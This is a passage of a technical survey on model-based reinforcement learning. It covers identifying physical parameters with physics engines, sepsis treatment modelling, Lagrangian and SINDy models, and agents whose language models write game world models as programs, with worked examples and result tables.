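| 1 kg | 0.71 | 3 m/s² | 13 m/s² |
| 2 kg | 0.20 | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| 2.5 kg | 0.10 | 3 m/s² | 7 m/s² |

If the second push gives 8 m/s², only the middle row fits both pushes. The extra 10 N produces an extra 5 m/s², so the mass is 2 kg. Of the first 10 N, 6 N goes into acceleration and 4 N into overcoming friction, so $\mu = 4 / (2 \times 9.81) = 0.20$, the same as in the sliding experiment.

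This assumes the force readings are accurate. If the force sensor reads 10% too high, the estimated mass is 2.2 kg, while the friction coefficient stays at 0.20. The model with the wrong mass still predicts every push as well as a model with the correct mass and accurate force readings, as long as the same faulty sensor measures the force.

A posterior distribution can show which parameters the data do not determine. When a block only slides to a stop, for example, every proposed mass fits equally well, so the posterior for the mass is as wide as the prior. Reporting only the best-fitting values would hide this uncertainty. *Information-theoretic Model Identification and Policy Search using Physics Engines* (2017) proposes keeping a whole distribution over the parameters, partly because several sets of values can explain a single observed movement of an object.

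*Learning to Slide Unknown Objects with Differentiable Physics Simulations* (2020) describes a program that had to estimate the friction and mass of different parts of an object from how the object moved when pushed. With no upper limit on friction, the program attributed most of the object's rotations to unrealistically high friction in some regions, when the real cause was an uneven distribution of mass. Its predictions of motion were still accurate while the whole object was on the table, but the object fell when its heavy side passed the edge.

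This is the same problem as in the table of pushes. The wrong model passed every tabletop test, and its error appeared only where mass and friction have different effects. Anyone relying on a physical parameter therefore needs to know which experiments produced it, as well as how accurately the model predicts.

In *Identifying Mechanical Models through Differentiable Simulations*, Song and Boularias (2020) divided each object into 70 to 100 small cells, each with its own mass and friction. In the tests with a real robot, the program learned from only two pushes, and a camera recorded the object's position and rotation before and after each one. This gave six measured changes (two coordinates and an angle per push), too few to determine more than a hundred unknown values. The program still located the heavy head of a hammer, the heavy side of a closed toolbox and the thicker side of an open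 book.

The maps show the product of mass and friction for each cell, not mass alone, because this product determines the friction force. Song and Boularias also assumed that the bottom of each object had the same outline as its visible top. A wrench on a table touches it only at the ends, and the program compensated for the wrong shape by assigning almost no friction to the handle. The predictions were accurate, but the handle's friction value was low because the handle didn't touch the table.

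Robots can choose experiments that determine more. Mavrakis and Stolkin (2019), in *Estimation and Exploitation of Objects' Inertial Parameters in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation*, sort the methods by how much contact they involve:

- **Looking only.** A camera can measure an object's volume but not its density, so these methods need prior knowledge, such as a known material or a typical relation between the size and weight of a fish.
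- **Poking, pushing or tilting.** These methods can be accurate, but they often need controlled conditions. In a simple push, the robot has to know the friction under the object and at its own finger, and the finger must not slip.
- **Holding the object and moving it around.** Sensors in the wrist measure the forces and torques. This is very accurate and gives the mass, the centre of mass and the resistance to rotation about every axis, but the robot has to be able to grasp the object.

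Correct values are particularly important when a safety check depends on them. In *Data-efficient, Explainable and Safe Box Manipulation* (2023), a robot first performs a short fixed sequence of movements with a box. A small neural network uses the resulting motion to estimate the total mass and a three-dimensional map of where the mass lies. If the map shows a load that the robot cannot handle safely, the robot stops before attempting the task. A person can understand why it stopped, which would be difficult with a policy that had only learned to avoid certain sensor readings. But a map that predicts the first few movements well could still put the weight in the wrong place, which would make the check unreliable.

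### Good enough for the policy

An agent doesn't always need correct values for the physical parameters in its model. For example, it can ignore a block's mass if it only has to slide the block to a target. Zhu, Kimmel and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Fast Model Identification via Physics Engines for Data-Efficient Policy Search* to set a rule for when to stop estimating the parameters.

Their program repeatedly runs the current policy on the real robot, searches for engine parameters that reproduce the recorded motion, and then improves the policy in simulation. Simulations are slow, so during the search the program fits a statistical model that predicts the simulation error for parameter values it hasn't tried. It uses this model to estimate the probability $P(\theta)$ that each candidate $\theta$ is the best, then simulates the candidate that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty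 about which is best.

The search stops when the likely candidates agree about the value of the current policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_{\theta:\, P(\theta) \ge \eta} P(\theta)\, \bigl| V^{\pi}(\theta) - V^{\pi}(\theta^*) \bigr| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Here $V^{\pi}(\theta)$ is the total reward that the policy would earn if $\theta$ were true, $\theta^*$ is the most probable candidate, and $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are thresholds that the designer sets. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy would earn 100, 98 and 101 under them, respectively. The sum is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the search stops, even if the candidates have very different masses.

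The rule relies on the next policy being similar to the current one, which many learning algorithms enforce. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that agreement about the current policy would then also hold for the next, but left the proof for later work.

The tests covered five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a seven-part body run. The masses in the agent's simulator started 10 to 15% too high or too low. Over 20 trials per task, the method earned more reward, and earned it sooner, than two standard ways of fitting the masses. This was a favourable test, because the "real" system was the same kind of simulation and differed only in the masses.

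An experiment with real robots is better evidence. One robot had to push a bottle a metre across a table to a second robot, whose reach didn't overlap with its own. If it pushed too hard, the bottle fell off the table, and if it pushed too gently, the bottle stopped where neither robot could reach it. After each push, the program re-estimated the bottle's mass and friction and tried 20 speeds in simulation. The bottle ended up closer to the target and fell less often than with PoWER, which learns a policy directly, or PILCO, which learns a transition model without a physics engine.

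The stopping rule has a drawback for someone who wants to read the model, though, because it ends the search as soon as the remaining errors stop mattering for the current task. If the bottle slides like the block, a model with a mass of 0.2 kg and one with a mass of 1 kg predict the same distance for a given speed, so the program has no basis for choosing between them. An engineer could not use the resulting estimate to judge whether the second robot can lift the bottle.

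### Gradients through the simulator

The methods of Scholz and of Zhu run the engine with different parameters and compare the results, without using its internal calculations. A differentiable physics engine also computes how much the predicted motion would change if each parameter changed slightly. A program can use these derivatives, together called the gradient, to choose which direction to adjust the parameters, and so fit them in much the same way as the weights of a neural network.

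For the sliding block, the derivative of the stopping distance $d$ with respect to $\mu$ is $-d/\mu$. Suppose the program starts with $\mu = 0.30$, for which it predicts 0.68 m. The derivative is −2.27, and the prediction is 0.32 m too short, so the program lowers $\mu$ by 0.32 / 2.27 = 0.14, to 0.16. The next steps give 0.194, 0.203 and 0.204. The derivative with respect to the mass is zero at every step, so if the program starts with a mass of 5 kg, it also finishes with 5 kg.

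*Interactive Differentiable Simulation* (2019) placed a differentiable physics engine, called IDS, inside a neural network trained to predict future images of a three-link pendulum. An encoder turned an image into three joint angles and three angular velocities, IDS moved these forward in time, and a decoder turned the result back into an image. The engine's calculations also depended on the lengths of the links, which training adjusted along with the network's weights. The lengths started from arbitrary values and converged to the true ones.

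The angles and velocities have their intended meanings because the researchers also trained the network on the true joint coordinates. The lengths had no labels, but their values depended on the value of gravity assumed in the engine. The angles of a freely swinging pendulum depend on gravity and length only through the ratio $g/L$, as the earlier pendulum equation shows. If the engine had used double the true value of $g$, the estimated lengths would also have doubled, and the motion would have looked the same.

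For comparison, the researchers trained a graph neural network on the first 800 frames of the pendulum's motion. In its predictions for the next 20 steps, the pendulum kept swinging upward in a way that Newton's laws rule out. A physics engine can't make that mistake, even if it has the wrong lengths for the pendulum.

They also used IDS to control a cart that had to swing up and balance a pole, or two poles joined end to end. The agent planned with its current model, carried out some actions, refitted the model to what happened, and planned again. The version with two poles had 14 parameters. All the masses, lengths and centres of mass started at 2, and the model became much more accurate after fewer than 100 observed transitions. Two standard algorithms without a transition model needed far more experience. They eventually earned higher rewards with the single pole, partly because the IDS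 agent had a limit on how hard it could push the cart.

The researchers report that the program inferred the correct parameters for the double pole, but it can't have inferred all three coordinates of each centre of mass from the data. The poles swing in a plane, so moving a pole's centre of mass along the axis of its hinge doesn't change the swing. The researchers say that different parameters may predict equally well, and they suggest that an agent could choose movements that tell them apart.

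Collisions produce a similar ambiguity. *A Survey on Machine Learning Approaches for Modelling Intuitive Physics* (2022) describes a differentiable engine from 2018 that inferred the unknown masses of bouncing billiard balls. A collision alone determines only the ratio of the two masses. In the earlier example, ball A lost 1.5 m/s and ball B gained 1.5 m/s, so their masses are equal, but each could be 1 kg or 5 kg. Someone has to weigh one ball or apply a known force to find the masses in kilograms.

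### A patient's hidden circulation

Known models also exist for systems that are much harder to measure than a pendulum. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The best doses depend on how much blood the heart is pumping and how strongly the vessels resist the flow, but doctors often don't measure these directly.

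In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control of Sepsis Treatment*, Thesath Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) estimated these hidden quantities with a simple mathematical model of the circulation, using intensive-care records from the public database MIMIC-III. A recurrent neural network took a patient's history as input and produced values for the model's variables. The model's equations then had to reproduce the measured vital signs from those values. The design resembles the pendulum network, with equations of the circulation in place of the laws of motion. The estimated variables are quantities that appear in medical textbooks rather than unnamed numbers.

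The agent used these estimates as part of its state and learned when to give fluids and vasopressors. A separate recurrent network summarized the laboratory results, so not all of the state was readable. For each treatment, the agent predicted a distribution of outcomes instead of a single average. The method also estimated how uncertain its recommendations were, so that a doctor could make the final decision. The researchers report that the learned policies agreed with clinical knowledge. They also found states with a high risk of death in which using vasopressors more often might help.

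The agent never treated a patient, and all the data came from treatments that doctors chose. Sicker patients tend to receive more vasopressors, so the records cannot directly show what would have happened under a different policy. The findings justify studying those high-risk states but do not justify changing treatment.

The estimates also raise the problem of the block's mass again. Leaving out the small pressure in the veins, the average pressure in the arteries is the flow of blood multiplied by the resistance of the vessels:

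$$65 = 5 \times 13 = 2.5 \times 26$$

Here pressure is in millimetres of mercury, flow in litres per minute and resistance in the matching units. Both patients have the same average pressure, but the first has a normal flow and relaxed vessels, while the second has a failing flow and tightly narrowed vessels. A drug that narrows the vessels might help the first and harm the second. Other measurements, and the way a patient responds to treatment, can help to tell the two apart. Researchers would have to compare the estimates with direct measurements of blood flow to find out whether this information is enough, because a model can reconstruct blood pressure well and still get the flow wrong.

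### Contact, soft objects and learned corrections

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons an engine's predictions can be wrong. The parameters may be inaccurate, the numerical method may introduce errors, or the assumed law, such as the standard formula for friction, may not quite hold. Estimating the parameters directly corrects only the first kind of error, and it can hide the others, as when the wrench's wrong shape led to a low estimate of friction.

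Contact is often hard to model. When two hard objects touch, their velocities change almost instantly, and small details of their surfaces affect the result. Contact also causes problems for methods that use gradients. If a simulated ball misses another by a centimetre, it still misses after a tiny change in its speed, so the derivative of the second ball's motion with respect to that speed is zero and gives no indication of which way to adjust it. IDS had no contact model. Song and Boularias used an engine that handles contact, but to simplify their gradients they assumed that the robot's finger stayed at one point on the object and never bounced off.

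Soft objects such as towels and dough have no single position and orientation, but a physics engine can approximate them as many point masses connected by springs. A block of 10 × 10 × 10 points has 6,000 state variables, because each point has three coordinates and three velocity components. The variables each have a clear meaning, but a person would have to look at a picture of the whole block to learn anything from them. The stiffness of the springs also depends on how many points the designer chose, so it isn't simply a property of the dough.

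One way to deal with the remaining errors is to add a learned correction $c$ to the engine:

$$s_{t+1} = \text{engine}(s_t, a_t; \theta) + c(s_t, a_t)$$

Zhu and colleagues mention earlier methods that learned only this difference between simulation and reality. *Combining Physical Simulators and Object-Based Networks for Control* combines a physics engine with an interaction network, the design Battaglia and colleagues introduced. The paper argues that engines lose precision because they have to approximate complex contacts. It reports that the combination was more accurate and needed less data than existing purely analytical or purely learned models.

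However, the correction can make the physical parameters less trustworthy. The real block slows down at 2.00 m/s². If the engine's friction coefficient is 0.30, it predicts 2.94 m/s², and a flexible correction can learn to subtract the extra 0.94. The predictions are then perfect, even though the friction coefficient is almost 50% too high. With a coefficient of 0.10, the correction would learn to add 1.02, and the predictions would be just as good. A single slide was enough to identify the friction coefficient before the correction was added, but no amount of sliding on that floor is enough afterward.

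Designers can reduce this problem by fitting the engine first and training the correction only on the engine's remaining errors, or by penalizing large corrections. They should also report the correction's size, which helps a reader locate faults in the engine even when the correction is a neural network that the reader can't interpret. For example, if the correction stays near zero while the block slides and becomes large when the block hits a wall, the friction coefficient is probably fine and the contact model is at fault.

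### Copies of real scenes

Robot developers now also build simulators from scans or videos of real rooms. They use these copies to train policies and to test them before a real robot tries them. In RialTo, a 2024 system by Marcel Torne and colleagues, a person scans a scene and marks its moving parts, such as a drawer. The robot starts from a few demonstrations, practises in the copy through reinforcement learning, and then uses the learned policy in the real scene.

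Such a copy can look convincing and still have the wrong physics. A scan captures an object's shape and colour but not its density, a limit that Mavrakis and Stolkin point out for cameras in general. To get the weight of a closed drawer and the friction in its rails, a person has to guess, use a typical value for the material, or have a robot pull the drawer and measure the force.

Many developers vary these values at random during training instead of estimating them, so that the policy works for both light and heavy drawers. This often helps the policy cope with the real world, but the simulator's mass setting then describes only the range of drawers used in training. An engineer who needs the weight of the real drawer still has to measure it.

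## Can an agent learn its model as equations or as a program?

Fitting a physics engine only works if someone has already written down the right laws. If nobody has, the agent can try to learn the laws as well, in a form that people can read. These methods differ in how much of the result is readable. A neural network with a structure taken from mechanics learns an energy that people can plot. Regression can return a short equation, and some agents write their whole transition model as a program.

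### Networks that learn energies

Physicists often derive the motion of a machine from its Lagrangian, which is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{T} - \mathcal{V}$. The Euler–Lagrange equation turns this one quantity into equations of motion:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \dot{q}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q} = \tau$$

Here $q$ contains the positions (the joint angles of a robot arm, for example), $\dot{q}$ the velocities and $\tau$ the motor torques. For rigid bodies the kinetic energy is $\frac{1}{2}\dot{q}^T M(q)\,\dot{q}$, where the mass matrix $M(q)$ describes how strongly the machine resists acceleration in each position. The equation then becomes

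$$M(q)\,\ddot{q} + C(q, \dot{q})\,\dot{q} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{V}}{\partial q} = \tau$$

The term with $C$ contains the centrifugal and Coriolis forces and can be computed from $M$, so an agent only has to learn $M$ and $\mathcal{V}$. In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) trained one neural network to output the potential energy $\mathcal{V}$ and another to output a triangular matrix, from which they computed $M$. Their program solves the equation for the acceleration $\ddot{q}$ and uses it to predict the next state. Training reduces the error in this prediction, so it doesn't require energy measurements.

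For a pendulum with a 1 kg weight on a one-metre rod, $M$ is the single number $mL^2 = 1$ and $\mathcal{V} = -mgL\cos\theta$, which together give the pendulum equation from earlier. If the training goes well, a plot of the learned potential energy against the angle should look like a cosine curve, and a plot of $M$ should be a flat line at 1. As with the physics engine, the scale of both functions is only reliable if some of the recordings include known torques. A person can check both plots, but the functions are neural networks, and the length of the rod doesn't appear anywhere in their weights. Plots are also less useful for machines with more joints, since the potential energy of a seven-joint arm can depend on seven angles.

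Ramesh and Ravindran compared three agents on seven simulated machines. Two had transition models, one with the Lagrangian structure and one with a standard network. The third, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), learns a policy without a transition model. The table shows the average return for four of the machines. The Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two almost identical starting states drift apart. When it is positive, small prediction errors grow.

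| Machine | Lyapunov exponent | Standard network | Lagrangian network | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −0.08 | 787 | 787 | 787 |
| Cart with two poles | 0.32 | 786 | 828 | 802 |
| Acrobot (two links, motor at the elbow) | 0.43 | 765 (failed) | 912 | 818 |
| Cart with three poles | 0.81 | 757 (failed) | 917 | 759 |

On the pendulum, the standard network's one-step error was about 30 times that of the Lagrangian network, yet the two agents earned the same return. The more accurate model increased returns only where errors grow quickly, but it needed less experience in every case. On the four hardest machines, the Lagrangian agent used 500,000 steps, compared with 2 million for the agent with the standard network and 10 million for SAC.

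The structure also makes the predictions more consistent with conservation of energy. In a machine without friction, the total energy should change by exactly the work the motors do, and the Lagrangian network's predictions came much closer to this than the standard network's on all seven machines.

But none of these machines had friction or touched anything. A real pendulum gradually stops, and no choice of $M$ and $\mathcal{V}$ can reproduce that without an extra term. *Physics-informed Neural Networks to Model and Control Robots* (2023) adds such effects to Lagrangian networks and to the closely related Hamiltonian networks, which learn the total energy $H$ as a function of positions $q$ and momenta $p$ and get the motion from $\dot{q} = \partial H/\partial p$ and $\dot{p} = -\partial H/\partial q$. *Integrating Lagrangian Neural Networks into the Dyna Framework for Reinforcement Learning*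 (2026) combines Lagrangian networks with Dyna, a classic scheme in which an agent alternates between real experience and practice in its own model.

### Equations from a library of terms

To get an actual formula, an agent can use SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics". A person first chooses a library of candidate terms. SINDy then looks for a combination of a few of them that fits the data:

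$$\hat{\Xi} = \arg\min_{\Xi}\; \lVert Y - \Theta(X)\,\Xi \rVert^2 + R(\Xi)$$

Each row of $\Theta(X)$ contains the values of all library terms at one moment, $Y$ contains the quantities to predict, and $\Xi$ contains the coefficients. The penalty $R$ favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero.

Take the same pendulum and a library of five terms for its angular acceleration: $\theta$, $\omega$, $\sin\theta$, $\omega^2$ and the torque $u$. With invented numbers, a common version of the method works like this:

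1. Ordinary least squares fits all five terms and returns $0.21\,\theta + 0.02\,\omega - 10.02\sin\theta + 0.01\,\omega^2 + 0.99\,u$.
2. The program deletes every term whose coefficient is smaller than a threshold, here 0.5.
3. It fits the remaining terms again and gets $-9.81\sin\theta + 1.00\,u$.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no more terms disappear.

The first coefficient is $-g/L$ and the second is $1/(mL^2)$, so a reader who knows $g$ can work out that the rod is one metre long and the weight has a mass of 1 kg. The Lagrangian network did not provide these values. However, the threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because if the pendulum had a little friction, with a true term of $-0.1\,\omega$, the same procedure would delete that term and produce an equation for a pendulum that never stops.

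*SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) builds an agent around this method. The agent collects some data with a simple starting policy, fits a set of SINDy models to different samples of the data, and combines them into one by taking the median of each coefficient. A standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), then trains a neural policy inside this model. The agent tries the policy in the real environment, adds the new data and fits the equations again. The spread among the models indicates how uncertain a prediction is, so a reader can see where the equations were fitted to little data.

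The first of three tasks was to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. SINDy-RL needed about a hundredth as many interactions as PPO alone. With so little data, two agents with neural network models failed to capture the dynamics well enough, and so did SINDy-RL when its library had only linear terms. Each method ran 20 times, so the result is fairly solid for this one task.

In the second task, a three-part swimmer had to move forward as fast as possible, and in the third, the agent rotated a cylinder in a flowing fluid to reduce its drag. In both, the agent couldn't compute the reward from what it observed, so it also learned a formula for the reward. The complete state of the fluid has infinitely many dimensions, but the agent received only two numbers, the lift on the cylinder and the lift's rate of change. Zolman and colleagues report effective policies for all three tasks. They also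 condensed the trained policies into short formulas.

### Short equations that fit and are false

People may trust a short equation more than they should because it looks like a law of nature. The equations learned for the cart and pole, for example, can only be approximate. The true acceleration is a fraction whose denominator depends on the pole's angle, and a sum of library terms can't express that exactly. Zolman and colleagues acknowledge this. Their approximation was good enough for the agent to learn the task, but they restart the simulation whenever the state leaves fixed limits, because the values in quadratic equations tend to grow without bound.

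The plain pendulum can mislead a reader in a similar way. Suppose all recordings show swings of less than 0.2 radians and the library contains $\theta$ but not $\sin\theta$. The best equation is then close to $-9.81\,\theta$, which differs from the true law by less than 1% over the range of the data. Near the top, at 3 radians, the true angular acceleration due to gravity is −1.4, but the equation gives −29.4. Preferring the shorter formula would not help, because both have a single term, but a recording of a large swing would.

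Gorodetskiy, Mironov and Panov (2024), in *Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model*, dropped the fixed library. They gave observed transitions to a transformer that had learned to write formulas from data points, built out of operations such as multiplication, sine and square root. A second program then adjusted the constants. For the angular velocity of a simulated pendulum, the transformer wrote

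$$\dot\theta_{\text{next}} = \text{clip}\Bigl(\dot\theta + 0.05\,\bigl(15\sin\theta + 3\,\text{clip}(u, 2)\bigr),\; 8\Bigr)$$

where "clip" limits a value to a maximum size. This formula is exact, and a lot can be read from it. The time step is 0.05 seconds, the motor can't deliver more than 2 units of torque, and the speed stops at 8 radians per second. The sine has a plus sign because the angle is zero when the pendulum points up. For a uniform rod, 15 must equal $3g/(2L)$ and 3 must equal $3/(mL^2)$, so with $g = 10$ the rod has a length of 1 metre and a mass of 1 kg.

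However, this transformer had already been trained on the dynamics of the same pendulum, using 5,000 recordings of 50 transitions each. Gorodetskiy and colleagues found that the formulas resembled the true dynamics only with this kind of training. A general-purpose transformer, trained on random functions, produced formulas with the wrong structure, but the agent that used them still learned the pendulum task with less experience than SAC or DreamerV3.

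The exact formula predicted much better over longer periods but did not speed up learning, probably because the agent simulated only one or two steps at a time. An agent's success is therefore poor evidence that its equation is true. Training the transformer also took 250,000 transitions, several times the roughly 40,000 that DreamerV3 needed to reach a good score. The method can't yet handle large problems such as an arm with seven joints, and it writes each formula from scratch, so one bad attempt can suddenly ruin the model.

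### Game rules as programs

Equations suit pendulums, but "the door opens if the player has a key" is easier to write as a program. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave their agent, EMPA, a small language for describing video games. A description lists the classes of objects and how they move, what happens when two classes touch, and when the player wins or loses. In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. In simplified notation, its rules might include:

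```
player touches box     ->  box moves one square
box touches hole       ->  remove both
player touches key     ->  player has key
player touches exit, has key  ->  win
```

EMPA receives a list of objects and their contacts, and scores possible descriptions with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{rules} \mid \text{play}) \;\propto\; p(\text{play} \mid \text{rules})\; p(\text{rules})$$

With ten classes of objects there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible descriptions, but a few contacts eliminate most of them. EMPA therefore plans how to cause contacts it has not yet seen, for example by walking across the map to touch an unfamiliar object. Replacing this strategy with random exploration made it fail badly in many games.

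The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured learning efficiency by combining the share of levels completed with the speed of completing them. EMPA was between one-tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 games. DDQN, a neural network agent without a transition model, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. EMPA finished all five levels of the game Bait in fewer than 1,000 steps, while DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two and did not solve the others within a million.

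These numbers partly reflect how well the language fits the games. The researchers took some of the 90 games from a competition that uses the same language, and modelled the rest on them. EMPA therefore started with a vocabulary in which the correct model was short. Taxi also depended on a vocabulary chosen by the designer, but here one vocabulary served 90 games.

### Programs written by language models

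Language models can write rules in an ordinary programming language, which removes the limits of a special-purpose one. The language model writes the code once, and a computer runs it to make predictions. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), this separation lets people inspect, replay and verify the transition model independently of the language model.

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, used GPT-4 to write two Python functions, one for the transitions and one for the reward. The state is a list of objects with names, positions and extra attributes (a door can be locked, for example), much like the states of Diuk and colleagues. In Sokoban, a first attempt at a rule could look like this, with the worker at $(x, y)$:

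```
on RIGHT:
    if a box is at (x+1, y):
        move that box to (x+2, y)
    move the worker to (x+1, y)
```

Suppose the worker is at (3, 2), a box is at (4, 2) and there is a wall at (5, 2). The program predicts that the worker and the box both move one square to the right, but in the game nothing moves. This single observation refutes the program. WorldCoder sends the failed example back to the language model, which might return:

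```
on RIGHT:
    if a box is at (x+1, y):
        if a wall is at (x+2, y):
            change nothing and stop
        move that box to (x+2, y)
    move the worker to (x+1, y)
```

The new rule fits the example but ignores that a second box would block the first one just as a wall does. It also lets the worker walk through walls when there is no box. Correcting each mistake requires its own counterexample, unless the language model guesses the right rule first. The data would also allow the silly repair "if the worker is at (3, 2), change nothing", but a language model rarely writes such a rule because it has seen a great deal of sensible code. The phrase "that box" also specifies which box moves, which the plain true-or-false terms of the 2008 algorithm could not do.

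Long programs usually need several repairs, so WorldCoder has to choose which draft to repair next. It gives each draft a beta distribution over its chance of leading to a perfect program, with starting parameters $1 + 5h$ and $1 + 5(1 - h)$, where $h$ is the share of the data that the draft explains. A draft that explains 60% of the data starts with (4, 3), a mean chance of 57%. After three failed repairs it has (4, 6), a mean of 40%. WorldCoder will then probably choose a new draft that explains 50% of the data over this one, because the new draft's mean is 50%.

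WorldCoder built a usable model of Sokoban from 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn puzzles with two boxes. WorldCoder had a head start, because the training data of GPT-4, which wrote the model, almost certainly included Sokoban. But that prior knowledge was not enough by itself, since an agent that used the language model to choose each action solved only about 15% of basic levels. Writing the model cost about $15, and after that the agent could act without calling the language model. WorldCoder could not solve puzzles with five or more boxes, because planning became too hard even with the right rules.

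WorldCoder requires its program to fit the data and to imply that some sequence of actions leads to a reward. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never received a reward, the language model may write a rule that rewards touching the key. The agent then goes to the key, which is useful exploration, but readers of the program can no longer assume that every rule has evidence behind it. *Twin* (2026) keeps such optimistic guesses out of the code. Its program must match every observed transition before the agent may act on it, and the agent looks for possible goals separately, when it plans.

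### Four thousand lines

WorldCoder assumes a world without chance in which everything is visible. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, wanted to model Atari games, which are harder to describe in one program. They had a language model write hundreds of small programs, which they call experts, each covering one regularity. One might set the player's horizontal velocity to −2 if the action is "left" and the player is on a platform. Another might make the player die on touching a skull. The system adds some noise to each expert's prediction, which turns it into a probability distribution, and multiplies the distributions:

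$$p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{w_i}$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next list of objects and $w_i$ is the weight of expert $i$. Suppose one expert assigns a probability of 0.9 to a velocity of −2 and 0.1 to a velocity of 0, while another assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. If both weights are 1, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the model predicts −2 with a probability of 69%. If the first expert's weight is 2, this rises to 95%. The system chooses the weights that best fit the recorded play and deletes experts with very low weights, so it can remove a wrong rule without rewriting the others.

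For each game, the system started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, and the agent then played for at most 3,000 steps. The table shows average scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, 100 points means the agent collected the first key.

| | Pong | Pong with three balls and opponents | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
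| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still loses at Pong by a wide margin, and PPO overtakes it after more than a million steps. The result on Montezuma's Revenge is more impressive, although in a separate test the planner reached the key in only 5 of 9 attempts. The researchers did not test more games because they had to patch by hand the object detection in OCAtari, which supplied the objects, for both of these.

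The model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's has fewer than 100, and according to Piriyakulkij and colleagues it lets the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist. A person reading the short program would notice these errors within minutes. Reading the long one at ten seconds per line would take eleven hours, and the reader would also have to keep track of the weights. Such a program is arguably no more interpretable as a whole than a small neural network.

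The objection is weaker for single predictions. An expert whose condition does not hold has no effect on the result, and the system predicts each attribute separately. A person can find out why the model predicts that the player will fall by listing the experts that currently set the vertical velocity, which may be only a handful. Questions about the whole program, such as whether the player can ever pass through a wall, remain hard to answer. Even the best version predicted the complete next list of objects correctly in only 31% of random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10% for WorldCoder, so many of the program's 4,000 lines must be wrong or incomplete.

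### Unknown games in 2026

The strongest recent work uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. The score for each completed level is 100 × (human actions / agent actions)², up to a limit, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25. The 25 public games have 183 levels.

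*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes an agent that writes its model of each game in Python and checks that model by replaying everything it has seen. When the agent runs a plan through the system's plan executor, the program predicts the next screen before each action, and the plan stops at the first wrong prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 games and scored 58.

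Two months later, *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reported a score of 100 with the language model Claude Opus 5. The agent completed all 183 levels in 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the human baseline. A Tycho model consists of four functions, which set up the state, update it after an action, draw the resulting screen and check whether the level is over. The language model chooses the variables, so the state can be a list of objects, a counter, a selected tool or anything else. The drawing function may leave cells blank when the model has no basis for a prediction, much like the taxi agent's ⊥.

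In one of the games, a program can match every observation so far and still be wrong. A bar of 64 cells shows how many moves remain. If the player starts with $M$ moves, then after $n$ of them $64(M - n)/M$ cells are lit, rounded to a whole number. After one move the agent sees 63 lit cells, which fits every $M$ from 43 to 127. After the second it sees 61, which narrows the range to 43 to 51. The true value is 50, but a program with $M = 45$ reproduces both screens and would predict the end of the game five moves too early.

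More exact models did not clearly lead to better play either. Using the older Claude Opus 4.8, Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of handling the model:

| Who builds or repairs the program | Score | Levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no program) | 79.1 | 157 |
| The playing agent, when it wants to | 85.4 | 162 |
| A second agent, when the playing agent asks | 88.5 | 166 |
| A second agent, automatically after every failed check | 83.1 | 162 |

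Automatic repair produced programs that matched the observed transitions far more accurately, but the agent scored lower than when it asked for help itself. The score difference comes from one run per method and could easily depend on the choice of games. The advantage of asking for help over having no program was more consistent across games. A program can reproduce every movement on the screen but omit the goal of the game, which makes it of little use for planning.

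*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether the agent needs a program at all. One version of the agent only had to keep a description of the game in plain English. The next version added a program, the one after that added regular prompts to simplify the program, and the last added exact replay checks with a fixed program structure.

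| Language model and effort | English only | With program | With simplification | With replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

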